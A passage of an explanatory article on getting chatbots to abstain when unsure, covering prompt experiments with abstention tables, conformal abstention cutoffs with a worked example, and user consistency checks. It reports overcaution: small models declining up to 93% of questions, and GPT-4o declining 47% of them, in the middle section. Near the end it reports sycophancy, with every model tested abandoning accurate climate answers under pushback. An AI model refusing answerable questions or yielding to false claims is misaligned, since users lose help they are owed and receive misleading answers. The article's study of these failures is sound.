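None of this would have been enough for Bing, which had the correct date, a warning about its cutoff and an instruction to search. It made its mistake when it compared the current date with the film's release date. An ordinary program can compare two dates without error, and a reasoning model can write out the comparison before answering. Either check has to happen before the first reply, because later replies tend to build on an early mistake.

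### Telling a model to abstain

An operator can also instruct the model to say when it doesn't know. Moon tested such instructions with 500 short factual questions on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. One prompt stated the scoring rule, which included a confidence threshold and partial credit for abstaining. A second prompt added one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

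The table gives the share of questions the models declined, with two larger models for comparison.

| Models and prompt | No scoring rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve small versions, without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Twelve small versions, with the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B), without the line | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Phi-4 (14B), with the line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
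| OLMo 3.1 32B, without the line | 9% | 66% | 67% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, with the line | 57% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

The line had a very large effect and the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the small models answered slightly more questions as the threshold rose, although a model that followed the rule would answer fewer. With the line, they already declined so many questions that the rate of declining could rise little further. Phi-4's rate could have risen much further, but it rose by less than three points.

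Individual decisions were inconsistent too. Without the line, a small model declined at one threshold but answered at a stricter one on an average of 13.5% of questions, a pattern that no fixed belief about the answer could justify.

One possible explanation is that the models had no usable estimate of how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, stated the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, the model should answer if the threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the small models averaged 0.037. Phi-4 reached 0.31 and Qwen3-14B 0.46, but on ordinary questions both still abstained about equally often whatever the threshold.

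How often a model abstains can therefore depend largely on the prompt. At a confidence threshold of 75%, the abstention rate was 24% when the prompt stated the rule as point penalties, and 35% and 10% with two paraphrases. A sentence that permitted the model to abstain, with no threshold, gave 55%. Asking for a short answer lowered the rate to 9%. Moon also cites similar findings by other teams. An "I don't know" instruction made Llama 3 8B stop answering most questions, and adding "Unknown" as an option on true-or-false questions inflated abstention. GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to abstain only if its confidence was below 10%.

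Small open models may be worse at this than the leading ones, which did abstain more in Kalai and colleagues' experiment when the penalty rose. But an operator who adds an instruction and sees more refusals still can't conclude that the model has become better at recognising its ignorance. The operator has to check which questions it declines. With the extra line and a threshold of 50%, the small models answered only 7% of the questions, and 82% of those answers were right. When Moon instead had a program show an answer only if a corrected version of P(True), the model's own rating of its answer, was above 50%, it showed answers to 46% of the questions, with 71% right. That comes to roughly 33 correct and 13 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 6 and 1. (The program had the advantage of being adjusted on questions from the same set.)

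Longer prompts don't necessarily help either. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested models on questions about public services. When researchers put example answers in the prompt, the models wrote less and were less accurate, and more of what they wrote had no support on the government's website.

### Setting a cutoff with held-out questions

A program that withholds doubtful answers needs a measure of doubt and a cutoff. Agreement among repeated answers to the same question is a convenient measure because it works even when the operator can't see the model's probabilities. Semantic entropy is one version of this measure. Kalai and colleagues tried a simpler version, which needs only two answers, as a safeguard on four leading models.

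Conformal abstention is a way to choose the cutoff so that the system's error rate stays under a chosen limit. It uses held-out questions, which are questions with known answers that nobody used to build the system. Suppose there are $n$ of them, and let $W(\lambda)$ be the number on which the system would have shown a wrong answer with a cutoff of $\lambda$. The developer picks the lowest cutoff for which

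$$\frac{W(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable probability that the system shows a wrong answer to the next question.

In an invented example, a developer has 199 held-out questions and wants a limit of 5%. The model answers each question ten times, and the system shows the most common answer if enough of the ten match.

| Answers that must agree | Correct answers shown | Wrong answers shown | $(W+1)/200$ |
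|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 120 | 79 | 40% |
| 7 of 10 | 98 | 21 | 11% |
| 8 of 10 | 90 | 14 | 7.5% |
| 9 of 10 | 78 | 8 | 4.5% |
| 10 of 10 | 60 | 4 | 2.5% |

The developer sets the cutoff at nine out of ten. This works because the next user's question can be treated as if it were shuffled in with the 199 others, making 200. If a cutoff lets through at most 10 wrong answers among the 200, the chance that the user gets one of them is at most 5%. The developer doesn't know whether the model will get the user's question wrong, so the formula adds 1 to the number of wrong answers in case it does. This can only make the cutoff stricter.

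The 5% limit applies to all questions, including those the system declines, so it is not the chance that an answer shown to the user is false. In the example, 8 of the 86 answers shown are wrong, or about 9%. The system also withholds 42 of the 120 correct answers.

The guarantee holds only if the user's question could just as well have been one of the held-out ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Even then it holds only on average, so the system might make very few mistakes about geography and far too many about medicine. The guarantee no longer holds if users start asking about different subjects or if current events change.

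Moon's cutoffs, though not conformal, depended on a similar assumption, and their results show how it can fail. At a threshold of 75%, a cutoff adjusted on TriviaQA did worse on PopQA, another set of factual questions, than declining every question would have. A cutoff adjusted on PopQA was merely conservative when applied to TriviaQA.

The guarantee still holds when a model repeats the same errors every time, but it can become useless. If the model had given the same wrong answer all ten times on 20 of the 199 questions, no cutoff based on agreement would have met the 5% limit, and the system would have had to decline every question.

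The method also takes a lot of computation. Each user's question takes ten answers instead of one, and then up to 45 comparisons to find which ones mean the same thing. Setting the cutoff takes another 1,990 answers and someone to mark the results, and the developer has to repeat this when the model or the users' questions change. Asking the model once to rate its own answer takes much less computation, though this too needs marked examples to set the cutoff. With one of Moon's models, a cutoff based on 100 marked questions did worse than declining every question, while one based on 200 did slightly better. Using all 2,540 available questions improved the results only a little more.

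### What a user can learn by asking again

A user can run a rough consistency check by asking the same question in several new conversations. If the chatbot gives three different dates of birth for one person, at least two are wrong, and there is little reason to trust the third. The check is most useful for names, dates, figures and references.

Checking consistency requires new conversations, because asking "Are you sure?" in the original one tests whether the chatbot gives in to pressure. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which every model tested abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. So when a chatbot changes its answer under pressure, that is poor evidence that the first answer was wrong.

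Agreement is harder to interpret, because users rarely know how often wrong answers would also agree. Suppose a chatbot has a 70% chance of being right, and when it is right, it gives the same answer three times in a row 95% of the time. If its wrong answers are mostly guesses and agree only 40% of the time, three matching answers raise the chance of being right to about 85%. If its wrong answers come from a common misconception, they may also agree 95% of the time, and three matching answers would leave the chance at 70%.

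Repeated answers can also agree because each search found the same outdated page, or because the question contains a mistake that the chatbot accepts every time. A user can find out whether the page is outdated by opening it and checking its date, but not by asking the chatbot again.

Asking a different company's chatbot is a somewhat better test, but the two may have learned from much the same text and may find the same web pages. Full Fact asked three Gemini models and ChatGPT about a video of a Unite the Kingdom march in September 2025. All four said it showed the May 2026 march.
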